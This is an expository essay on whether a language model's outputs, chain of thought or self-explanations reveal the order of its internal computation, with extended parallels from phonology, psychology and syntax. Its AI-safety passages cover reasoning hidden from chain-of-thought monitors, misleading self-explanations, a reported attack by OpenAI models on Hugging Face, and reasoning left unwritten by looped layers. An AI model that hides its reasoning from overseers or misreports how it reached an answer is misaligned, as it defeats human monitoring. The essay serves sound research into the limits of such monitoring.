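# Whether descriptions of model outputs or stated reasoning reveal the order of internal computation

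## What "order of computation" means in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its order of computation is the order in which its internal steps happen and feed into one another while it produces an output. The output doesn't show this order directly, so people infer it from a set of rules that matches what the model produces or from the reasoning that the model writes out. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades over whether the order of mental steps in human speakers can be inferred in the same way from grammars.

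An observer can describe how to answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" with two rules: find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. A language model may give the answers these rules predict for hundreds of cities, such as Austin for Dallas and Sacramento for Oakland, without following the rules in that order. It might find Texas (the *bridge entity*, the unstated middle item in a multi-step question) before Austin. But it would give the same answers if it had stored links from each city straight to the capital, or if it gathered facts about the state and a list of capitals at the same time and combined them at the end. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a right answer may come from recall of a stored text, from learned association or from a search through intermediate steps, and that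 accuracy alone does not show which. Two systems are weakly equivalent if their outputs match and strongly equivalent if their steps match as well. Correct answers show only that the model is weakly equivalent to the two rules, and an observer needs evidence of strong equivalence to conclude that it finds Texas first.

### From text to the next token

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, splits a model's operation into stages. A tokeniser cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through its layers to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, such as the one with the highest score. The program appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches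 a stopping point. Each run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and yields one new token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same kind. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on model architecture, describes each layer as having attention, a feedforward module, normalisation and shortcut connections. Attention computes the vector at one position partly from the vectors at other positions, which in an ordinary text-generating model are only earlier ones. It carries information about "Dallas" to the end of the question, where the model has to produce the answer. The feedforward module works on each position separately. Normalisation keeps the numbers within a workable range. The shortcut connections add a layer's input to its output, so a result from layer 5 can remain available to layer 30.

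### Four senses of order

Anyone who writes down the steps of a task has to put them in some order. This *order in a written description* is often partly necessary and partly a matter of convenience. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a typical written solution for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm: square 5 and 12, add the squares, take the root to get 13, and add the three sides to get 30. The squares have to be calculated before the root, but 12 could be squared before 5. The solution lists 5 first only because writing has to put one number before the other.

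*Order across layers* is the sequence of steps within one forward pass, from the first layer to the last. This order is a property of the model itself, but layer numbers don't always match it, because some models run the same layers more than once. In Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model Raschka uses as an example, 22 layers run twice, so layer 1 performs both the first and the twenty-third of 44 steps. A layer is also an imprecise unit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether normalisation should count as a separate layer and whether an attention layer should count as deeper than a simple linear one. They count elementary operations instead.

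*Order across tokens* is the sequence in which a model reads and writes text. A left-to-right model that writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin" produces "Texas" in an earlier forward pass than "Austin". Some language models don't work from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines DiffusionGemma, which starts from a canvas of random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly, usually 12 to 16 times. A token near the end can influence one near the beginning, and a reader can't tell from the finished text whether this happened.

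*Causal dependence* means that step B uses the result of step A. The observer of the Dallas question had this relation in mind, with the model using Texas to get to Austin. Dependence implies order, since the model cannot use Texas before Texas has been computed, whether in an earlier layer or at an earlier token. But a study that shows which of two results appears first does not thereby show that one leads to the other. Information about Texas might appear in layer 10 and information about Austin in layer 20 even if the model got Austin directly from Dallas and never used Texas.

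### Steps that have no order

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a run of a model as a circuit, a directed graph without cycles in which each node performs one simple operation as soon as all its inputs have values. In this circuit, step A comes before step B if a path leads from A to B. If no path leads either way, the two steps have no order.

A circuit can add four numbers by computing *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* at the same time and then adding the two sums, so three additions take two rounds. The description "add *a* and *b*, then add *c* and *d*, then add the results" gives the first two additions an order that they don't have in the circuit. A machine with a single processor would have to do one of them first, but it could start with either. Boman notes that simulating parallel work one step at a time changes the efficiency but not the function from inputs to outputs.

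The same trick of adding in pairs explains how a transformer can do so much work in so few successive steps. Adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds, and most of what a layer does consists of such sums. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimate the longest chain of operations in one forward pass of a standard transformer at roughly

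*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the vectors and *S* the number of tokens in the sequence, with the logarithms rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the chain; doubling the length of the text adds one operation per layer. With a slightly different set of elementary operations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the chain for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, at no more than 4,490 operations, and for its 27-billion-parameter sibling at no more than 11,662. The smaller model performs on the order of a billion multiplications for each token. On average, then, a couple of hundred thousand of them share each step of the chain.

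Barez and colleagues use 24 ÷ 3, which a child would work out in steps, to illustrate what this parallel work might look like. A written solution may begin by asking how many times 3 goes into 24. Inside the model, several attention heads (units within an attention layer that work side by side) may treat the expression as a memorised fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all at the same time. They offer this as a possibility based on studies of mostly smaller models, not as a recorded trace of that calculation. The example shows why "which of these comes first?" can be a bad question. The Dallas example may also be partly parallel, if the model works on "capital" at one position and on the location of Dallas at another, in the same layers.

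A transformer can apply a fixed sequence of functions to its input in one forward pass, as Nwadike and colleagues grant, so their claim that there is "no notion of sequential 'steps' within a single forward pass" is too strong if taken literally. Their main contrast is with a search, which chooses each step based on the last result and continues until some condition is met, however many steps that takes. A forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers, so longer computation needs some way to feed the results of the last layers back to the first.

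### Outside descriptions, chains of thought and self-explanations

In an ordinary transformer, information passes from one layer to the next and from a token to later ones, but it can return to an earlier layer only through text the model writes. What layer 20 computes at the word "Dallas" can reach layer 21 at a later position. It can reach layer 3 there only if the model turns it into a token, which then enters at the first layer like any other input. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, unlike an account written afterward.

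An *outside description* is a set of rules that an observer writes to fit the model's behaviour, like the two rules about Dallas. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which works from inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines what happens inside the model. The two rules are behavioural descriptions. No part of the model receives them, and they would still fit its answers if nobody had written them down.

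A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The program appends each token to the sequence, and every later forward pass uses it as input. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of the input from which it computes the capital. Each token also adds computation because, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes, it gives the model another pass through all its layers. In theory the gain is large. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised transformer can simulate any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) for *t* steps if it writes for *t* steps.

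Text that is available as input to later passes does not necessarily affect the answer. Later passes may ignore it, as Boman says, and it may be wrong without making the answer wrong. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chain of thought as computation, where the written steps help to produce the answer, from chain of thought as rationalisation, where they justify an answer that the model reached in some other way. Even a chain that does contribute may be incomplete, since according to *Opening the Black Box*, models often run several lines of reasoning in parallel while they write out one. Chalmers compares chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into the reasoning and often, though not always, give some insight into it. He adds that a chain generated for a system that does not use chains of thought plays no role in that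 system, and there is even less reason to expect the two to match.

A *self-explanation* comes after the answer, typically because a user has asked how the model reached it, so it can't have helped produce that answer. Traces of the original computation may still be available through attention, because transformers usually keep some internal results from earlier positions and reuse them for each new token. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model draws on those traces or on textbook accounts of how people solve such problems.

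A chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer, is easily confused with a self-explanation, which it gives afterward. Barez and colleagues include among their cases of misleading chain of thought one in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added two numbers. Its reply did not match the mechanism the researchers had found. This is evidence about a self-explanation, and it does not show whether steps written before an answer would have shaped that answer.

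How much of the order of computation can show up in text depends on how much happens between one token and the next. Sheffield and colleagues measure the longest chain of steps that passes through no readable text. In a model that reasons in words, this chain is no longer than in a single forward pass, however long the run, but in a model that feeds its internal vectors back to itself, it grows with every round. The issue became a public dispute in September 2026, after press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends its vectors through some layers repeatedly before it produces a token. OpenAI has not confirmed this design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, explained that such loops leave part of the reasoning unwritten. Raschka replied to the reports that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as extra layers do, and does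 not by itself suppress the chain of thought. He is right about the mechanism, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Why it matters to people who read the reasoning

Companies read chains of thought to check that their models are not doing something unauthorised. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and one policy expert told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was among the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Researchers also rely on them. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7 per cent treated the written steps as an account of internal computation and based a method or a safety argument on them. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did so. The sorting relied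 on excerpts, so the exact share is uncertain, but the practice is clearly common.

Someone searching a chain of thought for a plan to break into a server can succeed if the plan is mentioned anywhere, whatever the order of the steps. But an engineer who blames a wrong answer on a mistake in the third step of a written diagnosis is right only if the answer depended on that step. If the model reached the diagnosis another way, correcting the third step would not fix the fault.

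## Why the same outputs fit many orders of computation

Several procedures can produce the same sorted list, just as several can produce the same answer to the question about Dallas. One clerk can alphabetize a hundred names by inserting them one at a time into a growing list. Two clerks can instead sort fifty names each, at the same time, and then merge their lists.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such a system. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains the first two. A description at the computational level gives the mapping from inputs to outputs, here from any list of names to the same names in alphabetical order. A description at the algorithmic level gives the procedure, such as inserting or merging. The implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as clerks with paper cards or a computer chip. Only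 descriptions below the computational level include the order of computation. *Grammars and Processors* (Steedman, 1992) observes that even quite simple classes of language have very many processing algorithms. Steedman concludes that researchers should first work out what speakers compute, because the search for an algorithm would otherwise be far larger.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a computer model of the mind can match a person. A weakly equivalent model gives the same outputs for the same inputs, while a strongly equivalent model also follows the same steps, though it may run on different hardware. Sorting by inserting and sorting by merging are only weakly equivalent, but two teams that both merge are strongly equivalent even if one uses cards and the other a spreadsheet. Linguists use the terms differently, calling grammars strongly equivalent when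 they assign the same structures to the same sentences, but a speaker could still build those structures in more than one order.

### "Writer" and "rider"

Many Canadians pronounce "writer" and "rider" with the same middle consonant, a quick tap of the tongue known as a flap (D below). The words still sound different, because "writer" has a vowel that starts higher in the mouth. Phonologists explain this by assuming underlying forms, the shapes of words before any rules of pronunciation apply. The underlying forms here are roughly *rayter* and *rayder*, and two rules turn them into what people say:

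- Raising: *ay* becomes *ʌy* before a voiceless consonant (one made without vibration of the vocal cords, such as *t*).
- Flapping: *t* and *d* become D between vowels.

| | writer | rider |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying form | rayter | rayder |
| After raising | rʌyter | rayder |
| After flapping | rʌyDer | rayDer |

Raising has to come first, because flapping removes the difference between *t* and *d* that raising depends on. If flapping came first, both words would become *rayDer*, and raising would treat them alike. Karttunen (1991), in *Finite-state Constraints*, calls this perhaps the best-known example in favour of rule ordering. He classes the flap as voiceless, so the reversed order gives both words the raised vowel, as he reports for some Canadian dialects. Phonologists usually class the flap as voiced, in which case neither word would have the raised vowel.

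Both changes can also happen in a single step. Karttunen restates the rules as conditions on pairs of underlying and pronounced sounds. In his version, *ay* corresponds to *ʌy* if the next underlying consonant is voiceless, and *t* or *d* corresponds to D between vowels. Neither condition depends on the other's result, and the intermediate form *rʌyter* never exists. These conditions define exactly the same pairs of underlying and pronounced forms as the ordered rules. They can also describe the dialects in which the words sound alike if the vowel depends on the pronounced consonant instead of the underlying one.

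A speaker might use neither ordered rules nor a single step, and simply remember how each word sounds. A researcher could test this by inventing a verb, "to plite", and asking the speaker for the word for someone who plites. A raised vowel before the flap would be evidence against memory alone. It would not distinguish ordered rules from a single step, because both produce the same pronunciation for this and every other word of its kind.

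### Turning a sequence of rules into one machine

In "writer", neither rule depends on the other's output. Ordering seems more necessary when one rule creates the conditions for another. Karttunen illustrates this with the form *kaNpan*, where N is a nasal consonant whose exact sound depends on what follows. One rule turns N into *m* before *p* and into *n* elsewhere. The other turns *p* into *m* after *m*. The first rule changes *kaNpan* to *kampan*, and the second then changes *kampan* to *kamman*, which it can do only because the first turned N into *m*.

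A single machine can still go from *kaNpan* to *kamman* without producing *kampan*. The machine is a finite-state transducer, which has a fixed number of states and reads one string symbol by symbol while writing another. It combines two transducers, one for each rule, with the second reading each symbol as soon as the first writes it. Each state of the combined machine stands for a pair of states, one from each original. Where the first transducer turns *x* into *y* and the second turns *y* into *z*, the combined machine turns *x* straight into *z*. When it reads N, it can write either *m* or *n*. The path that writes *m* continues only if the next symbol is *p*, for which it writes another *m*. If any other symbol follows, only the path that writes *n* continues.

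Kaplan and Kay prove in *Regular Models of Phonological Rule Systems* (1994) that this works in general. If *R*₁, *R*₂, …, *Rₙ* are rewrite rules of the usual kind, each applied to the output of the one before, then a single transducer, the composition *R*₁ ∘ *R*₂ ∘ … ∘ *Rₙ*, has exactly the same input-output pairs as the full sequence. They credit C. Douglas Johnson with first noticing, in 1972, that such rule systems are no more powerful than finite-state devices, a connection they found independently later that decade.

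The theorem holds only if the number of rules is finite and their patterns are simple enough for a finite-state machine to recognise. A rule may use its own earlier output as context, but it may not rewrite that output. Kaplan and Kay give the example of an optional rule that inserts *ab* between *a* and *b*. If the rule could also apply to the *ab* it had just inserted, it could turn *ab* into *aabb*, then *aaabbb*, and so on without end. No finite-state machine can accept exactly these strings, because it would have to match the number of *a*'s to the number of *b*'s, and a fixed number of states can't count arbitrarily high. For the same reason, the whole sequence of rules may not run repeatedly on its own output without limit. With unrestricted repetition, rewrite rules can simulate any Turing machine.

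Kaplan and Kay also prove the converse, that every mapping a finite-state transducer computes can be produced by some ordered set of rewrite rules. An observer can therefore write ordered rules for any system that computes such a mapping, even if none of its steps correspond to them, so the existence of an accurate ordered description is not evidence that the system follows that order.

The combined transducer also works in an order, but a different one. An ordered grammar applies raising to the whole word before it applies flapping, whereas the transducer processes the first sound before the second.

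Combining rules saves steps but can require much more memory. In the worst case, the combined machine has as many states as the product of the original machines' state counts, so combining ten rules with four states each could produce more than a million states. According to Karttunen, a single transducer for Finnish was too large for the computers of the early 1980s. In 1983, the Finnish linguist Kimmo Koskenniemi instead used 22 transducers that ran in parallel and all had to accept each pair of underlying and pronounced symbols.

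The same exchange of steps for size occurs outside phonology. Stabler (2011), in *Recursion in grammar and performance*, gives an example from logic. Deriving *s* from the four premises "if *p*, then if *q*, then if *r*, then *s*", *p*, *q* and *r* takes three applications of the standard rule that infers B from "if A, then B" and A. Adding a rule that accepts all four premises at once reduces the proof to one step without changing which statements can be proved. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a machine, make similar changes automatically, usually producing a longer program that needs fewer nested steps.

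### What outputs can rule out

Outputs can sometimes exclude a whole family of one-step descriptions. Buccola proves this for what he calls classic Optimality Theory grammars. Such a grammar chooses the possible pronunciation that does best on a ranked list of constraints. Some constraints concern only the pronunciation, while others compare one underlying sound with its pronounced counterpart, ignoring the sounds around it.

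"Writer" and "rider" show why this restriction matters. The grammar must select *rʌyDer* for "writer" and *rayDer* for "rider". Both words have these same two candidates, which differ only in the vowel, and both have the same underlying vowel. The words differ in their underlying *t* or *d*, but no constraint of either kind allows that difference to affect the choice of vowel, so every ranking gives both words the same vowel.

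This result counts against one restricted kind of unordered grammar, but not against Karttunen's simultaneous conditions, because they let the vowel depend on the underlying consonant next to it. Karttunen objects that the standard arguments for ordered rules exclude only alternatives that match the ordered account in everything but ordering. The same caution applies to the Dallas question. An observer may be able to show that one particular direct method could not produce a model's answers, but to conclude that the model finds Texas first, the observer would have to exclude the other methods as well.

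### Evidence from errors, resources and response times

In *What Is Cognitive Psychology*, Dawson (2022) lists three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence: the relative complexity of different problems, errors, and intermediate states. Intermediate states are the most direct evidence, but researchers often cannot observe them in people.

Errors can show which parts of a computation several answers share. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Houston is the capital of Texas, and it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, El Paso or Lubbock. If it finds the state and then the state's capital, it should answer "Houston" for all three cities. If it stores a separate link from each city to a capital, its mistakes should vary from city to city. A consistent error would support the first account over the second, but it would not establish the order, because a model that looks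 up the state and the capitals in parallel would make the same error.

Limits on time and memory can make a procedure implausible even when its outputs are right. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory* (Eisner 2000) shows that with ordered rules, the time needed to find a word's pronunciation grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem. In Optimality Theory, no method is that fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is some reason to doubt that speakers run a general search through candidate pronunciations. However, the result concerns the worst case over all possible grammars, and the grammar of an actual language may be much easier to use.

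Response times seem to give more direct evidence about order. In a 1960s experiment, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise a few digits and then say whether a new digit was among them. Each extra memorised digit delayed the answer by roughly the same amount. Sternberg concluded that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one at a time.

In the early 1970s, the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that parallel processes can produce the same times as serial ones. Suppose that all the comparisons run at once and share a fixed capacity, which is redivided among the rest whenever one finishes. Suppose also that their durations are exponentially distributed, so a comparison's chance of finishing in the next instant does not depend on how long it has already run. One comparison alone takes 100 milliseconds on average. Two together run at half speed, so each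 would take 200 milliseconds, but the earlier of the two finishes after 100 on average. The other then has the full capacity and takes another 100. In general, *n* comparisons that each run at rate *v*/*n* finish at a combined rate of *n* × *v*/*n* = *v*, whatever *n* is. Each additional digit therefore adds 100 milliseconds, just as it would if people made the comparisons one at a time in random order.

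Townsend and others later developed designs that separate many of these cases. The experimenter makes each of two parts of a task easy or hard independently of the other, which gives four conditions, and sets the task so that both parts have to finish before the person can respond. The mean times *T* in the four conditions then go into the contrast

*T*(hard, hard) − *T*(hard, easy) − *T*(easy, hard) + *T*(easy, easy).

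Suppose each part takes 100 milliseconds when easy and 200 when hard. A serial process takes 400 milliseconds when both parts are hard, 300 when either one is hard, and 200 when both are easy, so the contrast is zero. A parallel process lasts as long as its slower part, so the corresponding times are 200, 200 and 100 milliseconds, and the contrast is −100. Researchers can also compare the full distributions of times to help identify tasks where a person can respond as soon as either part is done. The design assumes that making one part harder does not slow the other, which may be false if the parts share capacity. A contrast of zero indicates that the parts run one after the other, but it does not show which comes first.

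*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times, relative complexity and verbal reports cannot help to choose between computational models unless each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of brain state. That is probably too strong, since a pattern of times can exclude a model once researchers have independent reasons to accept its assumptions about how long steps take. But researchers can't infer steps from times without such assumptions. Times are even less useful within an ordinary transformer's forward pass, because an easy question and a hard one of the same length go through the same layers. Difficulty mainly affects how many tokens the transformer writes before it answers.

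### What the depth of a transformer implies

The limited depth of a forward pass provides the best argument for inferring something about order from outputs alone. If an ordinary transformer reliably solves a problem that needs more successive steps than one pass allows, some of those steps must have passed through tokens the model wrote.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, set out the formal version of this argument and extend it. They start from a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers of fixed depth, without a chain of thought, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve in a constant number of successive steps, with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. The circuits may include threshold gates, which can check in one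 step whether, for example, more than half of their inputs are 1.

The result assumes that the model's internal numbers have about log *n* bits of precision for an input of length *n*. If the number of bits stays fixed as inputs grow, the model is limited to what AC⁰ circuits can compute. These circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that they cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an even number of 1s. So a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision cannot compute parity in one pass for strings of every length. With a chain of thought, it could do so by writing down after each symbol whether the count so far is even or odd. This argument does not apply to log-precision models, because circuits with threshold gates can compute parity in a constant number of steps.

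For log-precision models, the argument needs a problem outside TC⁰, and the likely candidates depend on an unproven conjecture. One candidate is tracking the arrangement of five cups through a long list of swaps. If TC⁰ circuits could do this, they could solve every problem in the class NC¹, whose circuits use gates with at most two inputs and have a depth that grows with log *n*. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, or even smaller than P, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. So the conclusion that a log-precision model must use its written tokens to track the cups reliably at every length depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹.

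A long enough chain of thought removes the limit. Xu and Sato cite a theorem by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues that a transformer can simulate a circuit with *T* gates by writing a number of tokens proportional to *T*. But if the number of tokens grows only with log *n*, the model still can't solve anything outside TC⁰.

Xu and Sato also assume a non-uniform setting, in which each input length may have its own model. This strengthens the limits, which apply even to a model built for inputs of one length, but weakens the positive results, because companies train one model for inputs of many lengths. A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training will find them.

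All of these results describe what happens as inputs grow without bound. For a single input length, a shallow circuit could in principle contain a table of every possible answer, so solving one problem with fifty swaps proves nothing about the steps the model took. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated more concrete bounds for particular models, but applying one requires showing that no shorter computation solves the problem, and for most tasks nobody knows how to do that.

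Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show which steps the model took or in what order. With sixteen swaps, a model could write down the arrangement of the cups after each one. It could also combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then pair the results until one remains, which takes 15 combinations in four rounds. Or it could write the arrangement only after every third swap and work out the others within its forward passes. Xu and Sato represent such a problem as a graph, which a chain of thought can evaluate one node at a time, in any order that respects the dependencies. A model that feeds its internal vectors back to itself can evaluate all the nodes of a round together, so it would need about four iterations for the paired version and would not have to write any of the 15 results. Success on a long problem therefore does not imply that such a model wrote out any steps.

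## What linguists claim when they write a derivation

Linguists often describe a sentence as the result of a *derivation*, a series of steps in which a grammar applies rules to build the sentence. A derivation may begin with a symbol for the whole sentence, divide that into a subject and a predicate, and add the words last. Because many procedures can produce the same sentences, speakers don't necessarily go through these steps. Few linguists claim in print that speakers do, but they don't agree on what the steps describe instead.

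### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Recorded speech contains false starts, slips and changes of plan, so it reflects competence only indirectly. A grammar describes the competence of an idealised speaker who knows the language perfectly and never forgets or gets distracted.

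Such a grammar "generates" sentences, and some psychologists took this to mean that speakers produce them in the same way. They expected, for instance, that sentences with longer derivations would be harder to process. Chomsky replied that a generative grammar "is not a model for a speaker or a hearer". By "generate" he meant only that the grammar assigns a structure to a sentence. When linguists give a sentence a derivation, he wrote, "we say nothing about how the speaker or hearer might proceed" to construct it. He took the term from mathematical logic. The formula 2*n* similarly generates the even numbers, although a person listing them may just keep adding 2.

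*A Paradigm Change for Formal Syntax* (Ninio, 2022) quotes a later passage in which Chomsky explains why a literal interpretation would be absurd. The grammars of the time started from the largest categories and inserted words at the end. A speaker who followed that order would decide on a noun phrase and a verb phrase before choosing any words, and therefore before deciding what to talk about.

Chomsky also rejected an older belief that word order shows the order of thought. The French *Grammaire générale et raisonnée* of 1660 held that words follow the natural order of thoughts except in figurative speech. Diderot concluded in 1751 that French follows this order more closely than other languages and was therefore the right language for science. Asking speakers is also unreliable, because most of the relevant processes are far from conscious and people's accounts of their own knowledge may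 be wrong. Chomsky does allow, in a comparison with vision, that what people report seeing can be compelling evidence for a theory of how they see.

Chomsky still regards grammar as a theory of the mind. He thinks linguists look for the mental reality behind behaviour, and that a reasonable model of language use will include the grammar as a basic component. Ninio objects that psychologists need to know which computations speakers carry out, and that they cannot learn this from grammars of this kind. Chomsky's position implies that something in the mind corresponds to the grammar as a whole, but it leaves open what, if anything, corresponds to the order of the steps in a derivation.

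### One tree, several orders

A *parser* is a procedure that assigns a structure to a sentence step by step. Three rules are enough to parse "dogs bark": a sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP), "dogs" is an NP, and "bark" is a VP. The resulting tree has S at the top, NP and VP below it, "dogs" under NP, and "bark" under VP.

Three standard kinds of parser read the words from left to right and finish with this tree. A top-down parser starts from S and looks for words that fit. A bottom-up parser starts from the words and creates a larger unit only when it has all the parts. A left-corner parser also starts from the words, but it predicts the rest of a unit from its first part. Once it has an NP, it creates an S that this NP could begin and predicts that a VP will follow.

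| Parser | Before any word | After "dogs" | After "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | S, with places for an NP and a VP | fills the NP | fills the VP |
| Bottom-up | nothing | builds the NP | builds the VP, then S |
| Left-corner | nothing | builds the NP, then S with a place for a VP | fills the VP |

The finished tree doesn't show which parser built it. A test halfway through, after "dogs", would identify only the bottom-up parser, which has an NP but no sentence yet. The top-down and left-corner parsers are in the same state at that point, with a sentence that lacks its VP.

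Linguists can vary the order of a grammar's own derivations in the same way. In *Arguments for Top-down Derivations in Syntax*, Frank and Kotek use the sentence "Gromit ran home". The usual derivation works upward from the most deeply embedded words, so it joins "ran" and "home" and then adds "Gromit". An alternative joins "Gromit" and "ran" first and then attaches "home" to "ran". This produces the same final structure, but "Gromit ran" is a unit for only one step. Frank and Kotek prefer the alternative because they think it explains some patterns of acceptable and unacceptable sentences more naturally. However, they acknowledge that linguists can devise versions of both that give similar results, and they deliberately leave the timing of speech and comprehension out of their argument.

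A derivation can also combine the words of a sentence in a different order from the one in which a parser processes them. A listener hears "Gromit" first in "Gromit ran home", but could still end up with a derivation in which "ran" combines with "home" and the result combines with "Gromit". Whether that derivation describes anything in the listener's mind depends on how one interprets derivations.

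### Three readings of a derivation

The psycholinguists Phillips and Lewis (2013), in *Derivational Order in Syntax*, distinguish three interpretations, which they call literalist, formalist and extensionalist.

A literalist holds that the steps of a derivation are mental operations that a speaker can in principle carry out in the order given. On this view, some system in the mind can join "ran" to "home" before it adds "Gromit". Most derivations in current theories begin near the end of the sentence, whereas people speak and listen from the beginning. A literalist who accepts those derivations must therefore suppose that this system is separate from the ones people ordinarily use to speak and listen. Phillips and Lewis found few clear endorsements of the position.

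Merchant (2019), in *Syntax from above*, goes further, taking it as an axiom that derivations mirror the way the brain builds sentences and using this to argue against derivations that work upward. In "The boy is likely to be very happy to have arrived", such a derivation puts "the boy" next to "arrived" and then moves it up through the sentence, reaching the front only at the last of twelve steps. A speaker who worked this way would have to finish planning the sentence before saying its first word. But someone asked for a loan can say "How much do you" before choosing between "want" and "need". The example is persuasive against anyone who treats the derivation as a procedure for speaking, but it has no force against Chomsky, because he doesn't treat it as one.

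For a formalist, a derivation is a set of structures with relations among them that have nothing to do with time. Similarly, each line of a printed proof follows from earlier ones, but the mathematician may have found the last line first. On this reading, a person who understands "Gromit ran home" may end up with a mental record of all the structures in its derivation but have built that record in a different order.

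An extensionalist treats a derivation as just part of a method for specifying which sentences belong to the language. A different set of rules that specified the same sentences would be equally good, whatever its steps. Phillips and Lewis suspect that many working linguists are comfortable with this view, and it fits much of their work.

They object that extensionalists give up more than they realise. If a grammar only has to pick out the right sentences, judgments of acceptability are almost the only evidence for or against it. Its individual rules have no mental existence, so an extensionalist cannot say that children learn them. And if nobody carries out a derivation, it makes no sense to prefer it for being efficient or economical, as many linguists do. A linguist can answer the objection by dropping such claims, so it does not prove extensionalism false. But anyone who wants to keep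 them has to become a literalist or a formalist.

### Whether people have one procedure or several

Some extensionalists see describing the sentences as a temporary goal on the way to a theory of the mechanism. Others think linguists should study what speakers compute and psychologists should study how they compute it. Phillips and Lewis argue that the choice between these attitudes depends on whether people can build the same sentence structure in more than one way.

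An abstract description is *implementation-independent* if different lower-level systems can realise it. In arithmetic, for example, 48 ÷ 8 = 6 whether a person, an abacus or a computer does the division, and whatever method they use. A description is *implementation-dependent* if only one lower-level procedure ever realises it. If speakers can assemble a given structure in several ways, linguists have good reason to separate knowledge of the structure from the procedure for building it. But if every speaker uses the same procedure, a theory that leaves it out is missing a general fact about human language.

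Phillips and Lewis adopt the working hypothesis that all speakers of a language use a single procedure. Speaking and understanding both go roughly from left to right, and they know of no evidence that people can arrive at the same interpretation in different orders. Reading a sentence backwards, for instance, is difficult or impossible. They admit the evidence is limited and prefer their hypothesis partly because it is simpler and easier to refute.

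People find it hard to read backwards, which shows that they need words in their usual order. All three parsers for "dogs bark" need this too, so the difficulty doesn't show whether people use any of them. A listener might even work top-down in a predictable conversation and bottom-up in a surprising one. That would contradict the hypothesis that listeners use a single procedure, but it would be consistent with the general left-to-right direction of speech.

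Neeleman and van de Koot take the opposing view in *Theoretical validity and psychological reality of the grammatical code* (2010). They argue that a grammar is a higher-level description of the systems for speaking and understanding, not a store of knowledge that those systems consult. It states constraints that hold across different computational procedures. As Phillips and Lewis report, the paper supports this with a thought experiment about two computers that have radically different designs but use a language so well that nobody can distinguish them from native speakers. Most people would say that both computers speak the language. Neeleman and van de Koot conclude that the computers and human speakers share an abstract grammar that does not depend on the implementation.

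Phillips and Lewis share the intuition but think it is better evidence about how people use phrases like "speaks French" than about human language. The two positions can be reconciled, because many kinds of machine could speak French even if every human speaker builds French sentences by the same procedure. In 2013 Phillips and Lewis could still treat machines with full command of a language as hypothetical. Language models now come much closer to full command, but their fluency does not show whether they build sentences in the order humans do.

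The answer may also depend on the level of description. Phillips and Lewis note that people could assemble sentences in one fixed order while their brains encode the resulting structures in more than one way, for example, one for immediate use and another for long-term memory.

### A derivation as a timeless object

Phillips and Lewis say little about what a detailed formalist position would look like. Hunter (2019) develops one in *What sort of cognitive hypothesis is a derivational theory of grammar?*. The instruction "add *x* to *y* and then multiply the result by *z*" corresponds to the expression *z* × (*x* + *y*). The instruction describes events in time, while the parts of the expression all exist at once. In the same way, a derivation corresponds to a derivation tree, which records what combines with what and by which operation. Hunter proposes that a person who understands a sentence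 mentally represents this whole tree, as well as the final structure that the derivation produces.

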